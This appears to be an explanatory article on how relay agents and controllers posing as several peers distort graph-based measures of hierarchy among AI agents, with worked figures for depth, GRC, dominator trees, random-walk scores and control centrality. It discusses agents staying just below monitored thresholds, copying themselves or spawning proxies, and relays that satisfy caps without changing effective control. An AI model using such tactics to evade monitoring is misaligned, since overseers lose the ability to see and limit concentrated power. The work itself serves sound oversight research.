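# How relay agents and split controllers distort measures of hierarchy among AI agents

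## What are relay agents, and how can they separate apparent control from real control?

A relay agent is an AI agent that passes on another agent's instructions without deciding what they contain. When one agent controls a group of others, an observer can infer a hierarchy by charting who instructs whom, but the control that appears on the chart can differ from the control an agent really has. A relay adds a layer to the chart between the agent that decides and the agents that act, even though the same agent still makes the decisions. The chart also changes when one controlling agent appears as several separate ones, because the observer then sees several equals.

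### Agents and subagents

Most agents of this kind run on a large language model, the sort of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system in which the model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Two or more agents make up a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows. The agents may all be instances of a single specification running at once. Each instance counts as a separate agent because it has its own context, meaning the text it is currently working from.

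Usually, a main agent, or orchestrator, takes a goal from a user, splits it into parts and hands them to subagents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, describes the pattern in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In these tools, only the orchestrator has the tools for delegating. Each subagent works in an isolated context with a short list of permitted tools and returns its result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can also do some of the work itself. In the *AOrchestra* (2026) design, it chooses at each step whether to act directly, delegate a subtask through a tool call, or finish.

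Delegation can span several levels. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a software framework, lets subagents call subagents of their own. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, depicts a larger hierarchy as a tree, with an orchestrator at the root, manager agents below it and workers at the bottom. Tasks go down the tree and results come back up. Trees of this size are probably still uncommon in business. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other. Coding tools were the main exception.

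### The command graph

A command graph has one node for each agent and an arrow from each agent to those it instructs. In a system with one controller and 12 workers, the controller is the agent whose instructions determine what the others do, and a worker carries out actions and commands no one. The command graph of this system is a star, with an arrow from the controller to each of the 12 workers.

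A graph of all messages looks quite different, because workers answer. In the hierarchical mode of *AdaptOrch* (2026), for instance, a lead agent assigns subtasks, monitors them and reconciles the results, while each subagent does its part and reports back. If every report counts as an arrow, the 12 arrows become 24, and each arrow out has a matching arrow in. This matters a good deal for any measure that treats hierarchy as one-way influence, such as the one Mao and Tino's *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) applies to simulated agents that follow simple rules and use no language model. It rates a system as more hierarchical when influence runs mostly from higher to lower levels, and less so when interactions are largely reciprocal. By that standard, the command graph of the 13 agents is perfectly ordered and the message graph has no order at all, though the agents and their work are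 the same. Mao and Tino count how often each agent, as a listener, has chosen another as speaker, so their score depends on an earlier choice of which interactions to record.

A record of messages can also miss some of the influence between agents. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. They describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list. The shared file influenced several agents without instructing any of them. So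 a graph of links will include arrows that don't represent command, and a graph of messages will include some of those arrows and miss others.

### Two changes to the picture

Now suppose the controller stops writing to the workers and sends everything to a single relay, which forwards each instruction word for word. The command graph has 14 nodes and 13 arrows, and each worker is two steps from the controller instead of one. The controller has one direct subordinate and the relay has 12, so anyone looking for the agent with the most direct subordinates will pick the relay. The workers still do exactly what they did before. If three relays each forward instructions to four workers, the graph has 16 nodes and 15 arrows and resembles a small firm with three departments.

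The other change removes the visible top. Suppose the controller appears as three agents, each of which instructs four workers. The graph splits into three separate stars, with 15 nodes and 12 arrows in total, and no agent is above all the others. The three agents are apparent peers, meaning that they look independent and equal in rank but act on one controller's decisions. They might be three identities of a single agent, or three agents that take direction from a controller whose arrows are missing from the record.

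In computer security, the hostile version is called a Sybil attack, which Reid and colleagues define as a single party presenting itself as many ostensibly independent ones. Apparent peers can also arise innocently. If an engineer starts three copies of an orchestrator to save time and has them all follow one plan written by a fourth agent, a log that leaves out the plan will show the same three stars.

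### Relays and real managers

On the command graph, a relay looks exactly like a middle manager because each has an arrow coming in from above and arrows going out below. They differ in who decides the content of the workers' instructions.

Suppose the controller sends the order "translate file 7 into French" and a relay passes it on word for word. If the controller changes "French" to "German", the worker produces German, and replacing the relay with another would not change the result. Now suppose the order is "get the archive translated by Friday", and the agent in the middle decides which files matter, who takes which, and what to leave out. The controller still influences the outcome, but a different agent in the middle would have produced different work from the same order. Real, or effective, control is the degree to which the workers' actions change when the controller's decision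 changes, regardless of the shape of the graph. Nominal control is an agent's position on the chart, or the title its designer gave it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws a related distinction between atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, and open-ended delegation, in which it has the authority to break up an objective and pursue sub-goals. In open-ended delegation, the agent's task may even be to find and assign tasks for others. An agent in the middle of a chain with this authority is a manager. The paper also describes how a manager can turn into a relay without anyone planning it. It borrows from organisation theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. It argues that this zone is wide for current models because they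 comply with nearly anything that does not trip a hard safety rule, so each agent in a long chain may act as "an unthinking router". This argument is based on how models are trained and not on measurement, but it suggests that titles are a poor guide, since an agent with "manager" in its prompt may forward most of what it receives.

Some agents fall between relays and managers. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent directs a query to a specialist agent and passes on the full original context. The router doesn't change the content, but it chooses the recipient. If the 12 workers are interchangeable, that choice hardly matters, and the router is effectively a relay. If only worker 5 has permission to issue refunds, the router's choice helps determine whether the customer gets one. It seems better to treat relays and managers as two ends of a scale, and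 to ask how much the workers' behaviour depends on the intermediate agent.

Workers do little to expose the difference between apparent and real control. Reid and colleagues list agents' tendency to assume that a request from upstream is sanctioned as a risk factor, so a worker will usually act on a relay's order without asking where it began. Ordinary logs may not help either. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) distinguish an authority graph, which shows which delegation grew out of which, from an execution graph, which shows which event caused which. They prove that standard logs can be identical under different assignments of actions to delegations, because more than one assignment will fit the same entries if no field in the log names the delegation behind an action.

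Their result concerns authorisation, which differs from influence because an agent can act with one party's permission and on another's advice. But records of influence have a similar gap. An entry that reads "worker 5 received an instruction from agent R" would be the same whether R wrote the instruction or forwarded it. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know what R received, or to change the controller's decision and see whether worker 5 acts differently.

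### Ordinary reasons for an agent in the middle

Most intermediaries exist because they make the work easier. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its decisions tend to get worse as irrelevant material builds up. A subagent in *Orchestral AI* can read many files and return only the essential findings, which keeps the rest out of its parent's context. *MS-Eval* gives the same reason for using subagents, and adds that a specialised subagent may be better at its own kind of task.

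Agents also differ in their skills and tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent orchestrates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary.

Other intermediaries are added for safety. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes supervisory agents that sit between human operators and worker agents, check the workers' output and can suspend the workers. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes firewalls that stop agents in one part of a market from calling agents in another part directly. Requests must instead go through a monitored gateway. Although this gateway is added to increase oversight, it acts as a relay for any approved request it forwards unchanged.

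The presence of a relay agent does not show that anyone meant to disguise who is in command, because access rights or a monitoring rule can require an agent that only forwards instructions. Such an agent is slightly more puzzling than a human go-between would be. According to the same paper, a coordinating AI agent can in principle interact with every participant directly, which reduces the need for deep hierarchies. Even so, a relay is weak evidence of anything.

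### Why anyone would put a number on hierarchy

The main worry is concentration of power. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any single agent, orchestrator or collective of agents from amassing outsized power and computing resources. They propose continuously tracking interactions to find critical nodes, and suggest that methods for identifying powerful people in social networks could be a starting point. Their proposals are for a future large-scale network of agents, and they say that many of the measures have yet to be developed in practice.

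Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* notes that once agents hand work to subagents, users no longer see the workflow as a single thread, which raises the question of how they can understand and steer it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a graph of how information flows between agents. When such a graph gets too big to read, overseers also have a more everyday reason to want a summary number.

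Hierarchy might also appear where nobody designed it, leaving no organisation chart to consult. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a shifting "proto-hierarchy" in sessions of nine to 25 agents that ran for about an hour. I would not rely on this result much, because the experiment showed agents each other's scores and rankings, and the paper acknowledges that these design choices may have produced the pattern.

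*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable limits on a related property, agency (roughly, the capacity to act on one's own in pursuit of goals), and compares them to emission standards. Regulators could set similar limits on measures of hierarchy. Suppose a rule allows each agent at most six direct subordinates. The controller with 12 workers breaks it. If three relays are added, each with four workers, every agent complies, as it would if the controller appeared as three peers. Now suppose the rule instead requires every worker to be within one step of the top. The original star complies, but the version with relays does not. If the relays forward messages faithfully, effective control is the same with or without them, yet adding them brings the system into compliance with the first rule and makes it violate the second.

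The number also depends on what counts as one agent. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building agent systems, lets one node contain a whole system with its own internal graph. Drawing each relay and its four workers as one such node removes a level from the graph without changing the software. *Distributional AGI Safety* raises a similar difficulty for monitoring, since agents can copy themselves or create proxies and subagents.

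Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend metrics that change over time and that market participants cannot see. Secrecy may help against an agent that is trying to stay under the limit, but it doesn't help with relays that an engineer added to save context. A system with such relays would meet a cap of six direct subordinates whether the cap was hidden or published.

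## How do the main measures of hierarchy work?

A measure of hierarchy reduces the whole command graph to one number, whereas a limit on direct subordinates applies to each agent separately. The five relevant measures are depth, global reaching centrality (GRC), the height of the dominator tree, a random-walk score, and control centrality. For a plain star of one controller and 12 workers, their values are 1, 1, 1, about 1.01, and 2, respectively. The first four nearly agree only by coincidence, because each measures something different.

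*Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek, 2012) distinguishes three meanings of "hierarchy". The first is a ranked list, which needs no network. The second is a nested hierarchy, in which large units contain smaller ones. The third is a flow hierarchy, in which arrows run from agents on higher levels to the agents they influence on lower ones. A command graph shows a flow hierarchy. Depth, GRC and the random-walk score were originally used to describe flow hierarchy, while the dominator tree comes from computer science and control centrality from control theory.

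### Depth

Depth is the number of steps from the top of a graph to the bottom. *Hierarchy depth in directed networks* (Suchecki and Hołyst, 2013) defines it in two ways, which can give different depths when several chains of arrows lead to the same agent.

An agent's rooted depth is the length of the shortest chain of arrows to it from a root, which is a node with arrows going out and none coming in. Relative depth gives each agent a number, starting at 0, so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one and the gaps are as small as possible but at least 1. With a single root, an agent's relative depth is the length of the longest chain leading to it. In the star, every worker has a rooted depth and a relative depth of 1, because the only chain leading to it is one arrow long.

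Suppose that a controller instructs agents A and B, and that A also instructs B. B's rooted depth is 1 because it takes some orders directly from the controller, and its relative depth is 2 because the longer chain passes through A. Rooted depth measures how close B is to the controller, but it puts A and B on the same level even though A gives B orders. Relative depth puts every boss above its own subordinates, but it does not show shortcuts. As Suchecki and Hołyst point out, an agent at relative depth 1,000 could have an arrow coming directly from the root. An extra arrow can only lower rooted depths and, if it does not close a loop, can only raise relative depths.

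Loops are a problem for relative depth. If A instructs B, B instructs C and C instructs A, then A's number must be lower than B's, B's lower than C's, and C's lower than A's, which is impossible. Suchecki and Hołyst solve this with loop collapse. They treat all the agents in a loop as one node, work out the depths, and give every agent in the loop that node's depth. They reason that agents who can all influence one another belong on the same level. However, a single arrow can flatten a large part of a graph. In one of their examples, an added arrow closes two overlapping loops, which merges four nodes into one and considerably lowers the relative depth of the whole network.

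To get one figure for a whole graph, they average over the leaves, the agents that instruct no one. The idea is the same as with the depth of a lake, which is the distance from the surface to the bottom and not an average over all the water. For rooted depth, they take every pair of a root and a leaf with a chain between them:

D = (sum of the shortest chains from root to leaf) ÷ (number of such pairs)

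The star has 12 pairs, each with a chain of length 1, so D = 12/12 = 1. Relative depth gives the same result, with the controller at 0 and all 12 leaves at 1.

Suchecki and Hołyst tested their definitions on random graphs, in which every possible arrow has the same chance of existing. Rooted depth peaked when nodes had an average of about one outgoing arrow each. Below that density the graph was fragmented, and above it extra arrows created shortcuts and loops. When they collapsed the loops before measuring depth, it fell from its peak and then stayed at 2 over a range of densities. At those densities, most of the graph had merged into a single node, with a few roots above it and a few leaves below. A depth of 2 can therefore describe either a chain of command with one layer of managers or a graph in which nearly every node influences every other.

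### Global reaching centrality

GRC starts from each agent's reach. Mones and colleagues define the local reaching centrality of agent i, written C(i), as the share of the other agents that i can get to by following arrows, over any number of steps. GRC is the sum of the gaps between the highest reach in the graph and each agent's own reach, divided by the number of agents minus one:

GRC = Σ [Cmax − C(i)] ÷ (N − 1)

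In the star, the controller reaches all 12 other agents, so its reach is 12/12 = 1. The workers reach nobody, so their reach is 0. The gap is 0 for the controller and 1 for each worker. The gaps add up to 12, so the score is 12/12 = 1. Only a star can score 1, because a second agent that reached anyone would have a gap smaller than 1.

Mones and colleagues tested the measure on simulated graphs with 2,000 nodes each, averaging over 1,000 graphs of each kind. Trees scored 0.997. Scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few, scored 0.127, and random graphs scored 0.058. In the random and scale-free graphs, most nodes could reach a large part of the network, so the node with the widest reach could reach only slightly more of it than most others. In a tree, almost all nodes are near the bottom and can reach hardly any other nodes.

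They also added arrows to trees, requiring some to point down and letting the rest point anywhere. GRC was 0.775 when nine in ten of the added arrows had to point down, and 0.135 when only one in ten had to. Arrows that point up the hierarchy lower GRC sharply because each one can give a low-ranking node the reach of a high-ranking one.

The results for real networks are harder to interpret. Four food webs scored between 0.72 and 0.96, which makes sense because feeding relationships rarely form loops. Three peer-to-peer computer networks scored about 0.6, which seems fairly high for systems whose members are nominally equal. But when Mones and colleagues rewired those networks at random, keeping the number of arrows into and out of each node, the score was again about 0.6. The number of links each computer had was enough to produce the score, without any particular pattern of who linked to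 whom. A GRC of 0.6 for a group of AI agents would need the same comparison before anyone could call it high.

### The dominator tree

The dominator tree shows which agents are unavoidable. Agent x dominates agent v if every path from a chosen starting agent to v passes through x. Italiano, Karczmarz and Parotsidis (2021), in *Planar Reachability Under Single Vertex or Edge Failures*, use dominance to study what happens to a network when a node fails. This suggests testing for dominance by deleting x. If v can no longer be reached from the starting agent, x dominates v.

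An observer can build the tree in three steps:

1. Choose a starting agent from which arrows lead, directly or indirectly, to everyone else. In the star, only the controller qualifies.
2. For each agent v, list its dominators, Dom(v). This list always includes the starting agent and v itself.
3. Place v directly below the agent u whose list is the same as v's without v. *SSD Set System, Graph Decomposition and Hamiltonian Cycle* (2024) writes this rule as Dom(v) = Dom(u) ∪ {v}.

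For worker 5 in the star, the list is {controller, worker 5}. The controller's own list is {controller}, so worker 5 goes directly below the controller. The other workers also go directly below it, so the height of the tree (the number of steps from the top to the lowest agent) is 1.

In this case the dominator tree is identical to the command graph, but the two often differ. Suppose the controller instructs A and B, and both instruct worker 1. Neither A nor B dominates worker 1, because orders can reach it through the other. The worker therefore goes directly below the controller, although the controller has never sent it anything. *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union* (2013) notes that the arrows of a dominator tree need not exist in the original graph. Without the arrow from B to worker 1, every path to the worker runs through A, so the worker moves below A and the tree's height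 rises from 1 to 2.

Two paths between the same agents are disjoint if they share no agent in between. According to Menger's theorem, which Italiano and colleagues cite, two such paths exist exactly when no single failure in between can cut the connection. So if an agent is directly below the controller in the dominator tree, but the command graph has no arrow from the controller to that agent, at least two disjoint paths lead from the controller to the agent. If the dominator tree is tall, some agents depend on a long series of other agents, any one of which could cut them off.

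The literature on dominators covers failures and the analysis of computer programs, and using the height of the dominator tree to measure hierarchy extends that work. Italiano and colleagues list several algorithms whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, so the method would work for thousands of agents.

### The random-walk score

If orders travel along the arrows in a network, an observer can look for their source by following the arrows backward. *Random walk hierarchy measure* (Czégel and Palla, 2015) does this with imaginary walkers that start at every node and move against the arrows. If the walkers gather on a few nodes, those nodes are likely sources of instructions and the network is hierarchical. If the walkers are spread evenly, no source stands out.

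A walker on agent j moves up to agent i, one of those that instruct j, with this probability:

P(j → i) = 1/(number of agents that instruct j) × 1/(number of agents that i instructs)

A walker that doesn't move up stays where it is. The second factor accounts for a boss with many subordinates having less time for each. In the star, each worker has one boss and that boss has 12 subordinates, so a walker on a worker moves up with probability 1/12 and stays put with probability 11/12. A walker that reaches the controller stays there.

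Left alone, all the walkers would end up with the controller, and the workers would make no difference to the result. Czégel and Palla therefore add fresh walkers to every node in each round, let all of them move, and then scale the total back to 1. Because of this rescaling, older walkers count for less and less. A parameter called λ sets how far a walker travels before its weight falls to about 37 per cent of the original. The densities eventually stop changing, and the hierarchy score is

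H = (standard deviation of the densities) ÷ (mean density)

With λ = 4, the controller in the star holds about 35 per cent of the walkers and each worker holds about 5.5 per cent. The mean is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and the standard deviation is slightly larger, which gives H ≈ 1.01. Czégel and Palla also derive a formula for any star:

H = √(N − 1) × e^(1/λ) ÷ [(N − 1)(e^(1/λ) − 1) + 1]

For N = 13 it gives 4.448/4.408 = 1.009, so the score, unlike GRC, can exceed 1. The score falls as a star grows, to 0.44 with 100 workers and 0.14 with 1,000, while GRC stays at 1 for a star of any size.

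Czégel and Palla chose λ = 4 as a compromise. They wanted walkers to travel far enough to capture the shape of the whole network, but if λ is too high, the score becomes infinite for infinitely large trees. The lowest value at which this can happen is about 4.48, for trees in which every boss has four subordinates, so they took the largest whole number below it. Using the same λ for all networks makes scores comparable, though a different value would have changed every score in this section that comes from the formula.

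To check the ranking, they applied the method to a food web from a Florida wildlife refuge. The method's ordering of the species had a rank correlation of 0.593 with the feeding levels that ecologists had assigned, compared with roughly zero after random rewiring. This is decent agreement, but on only one network. In a wider comparison, networks of genes that regulate one another had some of the highest scores, yet they scored lower than randomly rewired networks with the same number of links at each node. As with GRC, a high score can come from these link counts.

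### Control centrality

Control centrality measures how much of a system someone could steer by acting on a single node. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2012), in *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks*, give each node a state, a single number that changes over time according to a weighted sum of the states of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The control centrality of node i is the number of independent dimensions of the whole system that an outside signal entering at i can push to any desired value. It equals the rank of the matrix whose columns are b, Ab, A²b and so on, where A contains the weights of the arrows and b marks node i. Exact weights are usually unknown, so Liu and colleagues use the highest rank the matrix can have, which almost all choices of weights produce.

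In the star, the signal goes into the controller and from there to all 12 workers at once, multiplied by a fixed weight for each worker. Someone who steers the controller can bring any one worker to any state, but cannot choose two workers' states independently, because the signal that sets one also sets the other. The controller's control centrality is therefore 2, one for itself and one for a single worker, and it would still be 2 with 1,000 workers.

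Liu and colleagues prove that in a graph without loops, the control centrality of a node equals its layer number. Agents with no outgoing arrows are in layer 1. Once those are removed, the agents that now have no outgoing arrows are in layer 2, and so on until no agents are left. In the star, the workers are in layer 1 and the controller is in layer 2. An agent's layer depends on the longest chain below it, so in a loop-free graph with one root, the root's control centrality is the largest relative depth plus one. Reporting both numbers therefore gives no more information than reporting either one.

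Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation in real networks between a node's control centrality and the number of nodes it could reach. In a network of company ownership, even the most powerful node could steer only about one per cent of the system. In a dense network of contacts within an organisation, many nodes could each steer the whole system.

A control centrality of 2 seems too low for a controller that tells 12 workers what to do. The score is low because the model behind it gives each node a single state, which the node passes along every outgoing arrow. An orchestrator agent can send "translate file 7" to one worker and "check the figures" to another. Mones and colleagues compared GRC with an earlier measure based on the same kind of model, the number of nodes that an outsider must steer to control a whole network. They expected hierarchical networks to be easier to control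 but found them harder. When they switched to a model in which a node can send different signals along different arrows, the relation reversed for nearly every type of network. Among networks of trust, for example, the correlation between GRC and the number of nodes to steer went from 0.97 to −0.98. An orchestrator works more like a node in the second model, so control centrality is better read as a layer number than as an estimate of the controller's power.

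### When replies count as arrows

Everything so far assumes that arrows stand only for commands. If the 12 workers report back and an observer counts each report as an arrow, GRC falls from 1 to 0. Each worker now has an arrow to the controller and can reach the other 11 workers through it. All 13 agents therefore have a reach of 12/12, so all 13 gaps are 0.

GRC falls gradually if only some workers reply. Each worker that replies reduces its own gap to zero, so with k replies GRC is (12 − k)/12. It is 0.92 with one reply and 0.5 with six.

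Mones and colleagues regard this as correct, since two nodes that influence each other equally should have equal rank. They avoided the problem in their own data by drawing each arrow from the node with the larger effect to the node with the smaller one. Under that rule, a routine report would not get an arrow, but someone must first judge which effect is larger. Their email network of 156 people at the energy company Enron had many loops and a GRC of only 0.038, even though the company had managers.

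Two variants of GRC preserve some of the difference. One counts only the agents within m steps, and *Hierarchy and control of ageing-related methylation networks* uses it with m from 2 to 5. With m = 1, a worker that replies reaches only the controller, and the star with 12 replies scores 0.92. With m = 2, the score is 0 again. The other variant, from Mones and colleagues, is for undirected links and gives more weight to nearby nodes. If each exchange between controller and worker is one such link, the controller scores 1 and each worker 0.54, for a GRC of 0.46. The same conversations can produce 1, 0.92, 0.46 or 0, depending on how the observer records them.

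Replies affect the other measures in different ways:

- **Depth.** A single reply gives the controller an incoming arrow, so the graph no longer has a root and rooted depth is undefined. Suchecki and Hołyst enter such cases as 0. With loop collapse, the controller merges with the workers that reply, and depth stays at 1 until the twelfth reply, when everything merges and it drops to 0.
- **Random-walk score.** With all 12 replies, walkers move from the controller to each worker exactly as often as they move back. Every agent ends up with 1/13 of them, and H is 0.
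- **Dominator tree.** The height is still 1 if the tree starts from the controller. But now every agent can reach every other, so the tree can start anywhere. If it starts from worker 5, the controller is on the second level, the other 11 workers are below it, and the height is 2.
- **Control centrality.** The controller stays at 2, but every worker that replies rises to 3, because a signal can now go from that worker to the controller and on to another worker. By this measure, the workers outrank their controller.

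An observer who already knows which agent is in charge can keep replies from affecting depth and the dominator tree by using that agent as the starting point. This doesn't help an observer who is using either measure to find out which agent is in charge.

### Star, tree or chain

Even with commands alone, the measures disagree about which shape is the most hierarchical. Thirteen agents can form a star. They can also form a tree, with a controller, three managers and three workers under each manager, or a chain in which each agent instructs the next. The formulas give these values:

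| Measure | Star | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, rooted or relative | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| GRC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Height of dominator tree | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Random-walk score (λ = 4) | 1.01 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Control centrality of the controller | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The star scores highest on GRC, the tree on the random-walk score, and the chain on every other measure. For Mones and colleagues, hierarchy means that agents differ in how much of the network they influence. They describe trees as maximally hierarchical, but the GRC formula gives a perfect score only to a star. The discrepancy is very small in a tree of 2,000 nodes but noticeable in a small group. Coscia (2021) objects to it in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, using a small tree that he considers a perfect hierarchy but that scores 0.89. He finds the simplest alternative, the share of arrows that are not part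 of any loop, too lenient because it gives a perfect score of 1 to every graph without loops, which would include all three shapes in the table.

Czégel and Palla favour a pyramid, with levels that widen towards the bottom. They argue that a good hierarchy lets leaders reach everyone in a few steps without giving anyone too many direct subordinates. A chain requires too many steps, while a star gives its leader too many direct subordinates. Tomašev and colleagues observed that groups of AI agents have less need for deep hierarchies, so the argument fits them less well than it fits human organisations. It still partly applies where a long context makes a model's decisions worse.

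Suchecki and Hołyst avoid this dispute by saying that they measure one aspect of hierarchy and do not define it. In *Why we live in hierarchies*, Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017) ask their readers to choose between a star and a set of layers and answer that it depends on the context, even though Vicsek is one of the inventors of GRC. For an overseer worried about one agent directing all the others, GRC is the closest fit of the five measures, and it rightly treats the star as the extreme case. Depth is more useful to an overseer who wants to know how many agents an order passes through before anyone acts on it, and the star has the lowest depth of the three.

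## How do relay agents change each measure?

Adding relays to a star usually raises its depth and lowers its GRC. The same group can therefore look more hierarchical by one measure and less hierarchical by another, although the controller decides exactly as much as before. How far each number moves depends on where the relays sit, and four arrangements of the 12 workers show the range:

- Single relay: the controller instructs one relay, which instructs all 12 workers.
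- Divided relays: the controller instructs three relays, and each of them instructs four workers.
- Shared relays: the controller instructs two relays, and each of them instructs all 12 workers.
- Relay plus direct links: the controller instructs one relay and all 12 workers, and the relay instructs the 12 workers as well.

All four arrangements could occur in ordinary systems. Subagents in *Orchestral AI* can call subagents of their own, which puts agents in a row. According to *Emergence of Agentic AI*, one merit of a layered tree is that it can add agents at the lower levels without overwhelming the orchestrator. Two shared relays could be a main channel and its backup, and direct links might remain from before the relay was installed.

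The table counts commands only and ignores replies. It also assumes that every relay forwards instructions word for word.

| | Star | Single relay | Divided relays | Shared relays | Relay plus direct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 13 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Arrows | 12 | 13 | 15 | 26 | 25 |
| Rooted depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relative depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GRC | 1 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.878 | 0.929 |
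| Height of dominator tree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Random-walk score (λ = 4) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Control centrality of the controller | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Some simpler measures would not change. Czégel and Palla describe one by the sociologist David Krackhardt. Of all the pairs of agents with a path between them, it measures the share whose path runs only one way. Another is the share of arrows outside any loop. Both equal 1 in all five graphs because none contains a loop. But both would also equal 1 for a chain of 13 agents, so they would not distinguish it from the star.

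### A single relay

With one relay in the middle, the only chain from the controller to a worker is two arrows long, so both kinds of depth go from 1 to 2.

For GRC, the controller reaches all 13 other agents, the relay reaches 12 of the 13, and the workers reach nobody. The gaps below the highest reach are 0 for the controller, 1/13 for the relay and 1 for each worker:

GRC = (12 + 1/13) ÷ 13 = 157/169 = 0.929

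The score falls because there are more agents. GRC divides the sum of the gaps by the number of agents minus one, so each new agent adds 1 to the denominator. A thirteenth worker would also add 1 to the numerator, and the score would stay at 1. The relay adds only 1/13 to the numerator because it can reach almost everyone the controller can. The controller's reach is 1 in both cases, but the next highest reach rises from 0 in the star to 0.923 with the relay, so an observer who ranks agents by reach will see two that look nearly equal.

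The dominator tree gains a level because every path to a worker now crosses the relay. The extra level correctly reflects a point of failure, since all 12 workers are cut off if the relay stops working. It is misleading only if the observer takes it to mean that there is a new decision-maker.

The random-walk score needs a little more work. Let w, r and c be the densities of walkers on a worker, the relay and the controller, each multiplied by the number of agents so that the average density is 1. In these units, each round adds f = e^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.284 fresh walkers to every agent. A walker on a worker moves up with probability 1/12, because the relay has 12 subordinates. A walker on the relay always moves up, because the controller has only one. The densities stop changing when

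w = (11/12)(w + f) ÷ (1 + f), which gives w = 0.709

r = (w + f) ÷ (1 + f), which gives r = 0.773

c = (r + f + c + f) ÷ (1 + f), which gives c = 4.722

The score H is the square root of the average squared density minus 1. The squared densities add up to 28.92, so H = √(28.92/14 − 1) = 1.03, compared with 1.01 for the star. The controller holds 34 per cent of the walkers, the relay 5.5 per cent and each worker 5.1 per cent. Walkers pass straight through the relay, so this method treats it almost like another worker. A single relay distorts this measure less than any other in the table.

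Control centrality rises from 2 to 3. Liu and colleagues proved that in a loop-free graph it equals the controller's layer, and the workers are now in layer 1, the relay in layer 2 and the controller in layer 3. The extra dimension is the state of the relay itself, so the increase doesn't mean that the controller gained power over its workers by moving further from them. Someone steering the controller can still set only one worker independently, just as in the star.

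### Several relays in a row

Suppose k relays stand one behind another between the controller and n workers. There are n + k + 1 agents, and the controller reaches all of the others. The relay nearest the controller reaches everyone except the controller and itself, so its gap is 1/(n + k). The next relay's gap is 2/(n + k), and so on down to k/(n + k) for the relay that instructs the workers. Together the relays' gaps come to k(k + 1)/(2(n + k)). Each worker has a gap of 1, which adds n. Dividing the total by n + k gives

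GRC = [n + k(k + 1) ÷ (2(n + k))] ÷ (n + k)

Writing M for n + k and rearranging makes the behaviour easier to see:

GRC = 1/2 + 1/(2M) + n(n − 1)/(2M²)

Each new relay increases M, which shrinks both of the later terms and so lowers GRC. GRC approaches 1/2 as the row gets longer but never reaches it. With a single worker, the whole graph is a chain, the last term is zero, and the formula becomes N/(2(N − 1)), where N is the number of agents. Czégel and Palla give the same expression for a chain.

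The limit is 1/2 because nearly all the agents in a very long row are relays. Their reaches are spread evenly from almost everyone to almost no one, so the average gap is about 1/2. The 12 workers still have the largest gaps, but they are too few to change the average much.

For 12 workers, the figures are:

| Relays in a row | Depth and dominator height | GRC | Random-walk score | Control centrality |
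|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.929 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.827 | 1.04 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.731 | 1.01 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.659 | 0.95 | 12 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.510 | 0.44 | 102 |

Each relay raises control centrality by one because it adds a layer below the controller. With k relays, control centrality is k + 2, regardless of the number of workers. Each relay also raises depth and dominator height by one, because there is only one path and every relay is on it.

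The random-walk score rises and then falls as relays are added. A few relays funnel more walkers towards the controller, making it stand out. But as the row of relays gets longer, most walkers decay before they reach the top, and the relays in the middle all hold close to the average density. With six relays, the score returns to its value with no relays, so an observer using this measure alone could not tell a star from a chain of command seven steps deep.

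### Relays that divide the workers

With three relays and four workers under each, both depths are 2, as with a single relay. Each worker has only one incoming arrow, so the dominator tree has the same shape as the command graph and its height is also 2.

GRC falls less than it does with a single relay. There are 16 agents. Each relay reaches only its own four workers, or 4/15 of the others, so its gap is 11/15:

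GRC = (12 + 3 × 11/15) ÷ 15 = 14.2/15 = 0.947

A relay with a small department resembles a worker in its reach, so it adds almost as much to the top of the fraction as to the bottom. For any number of relays, r, that divide the 12 workers between them, the relays' reaches add up to 12/(12 + r), and the formula simplifies to

GRC = 1 − 12/(12 + r)²

The first relay lowers GRC from 1 to 0.929. Each further relay raises it part of the way back, to 0.939 with two relays, 0.947 with three and 0.963 with six. Depth stays at 2 from the first relay onwards.

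The GRC formula doesn't include department size. If one relay had ten workers and the other two had one each, GRC would still be 0.947, but the random-walk score would fall from 1.59 to 1.34.

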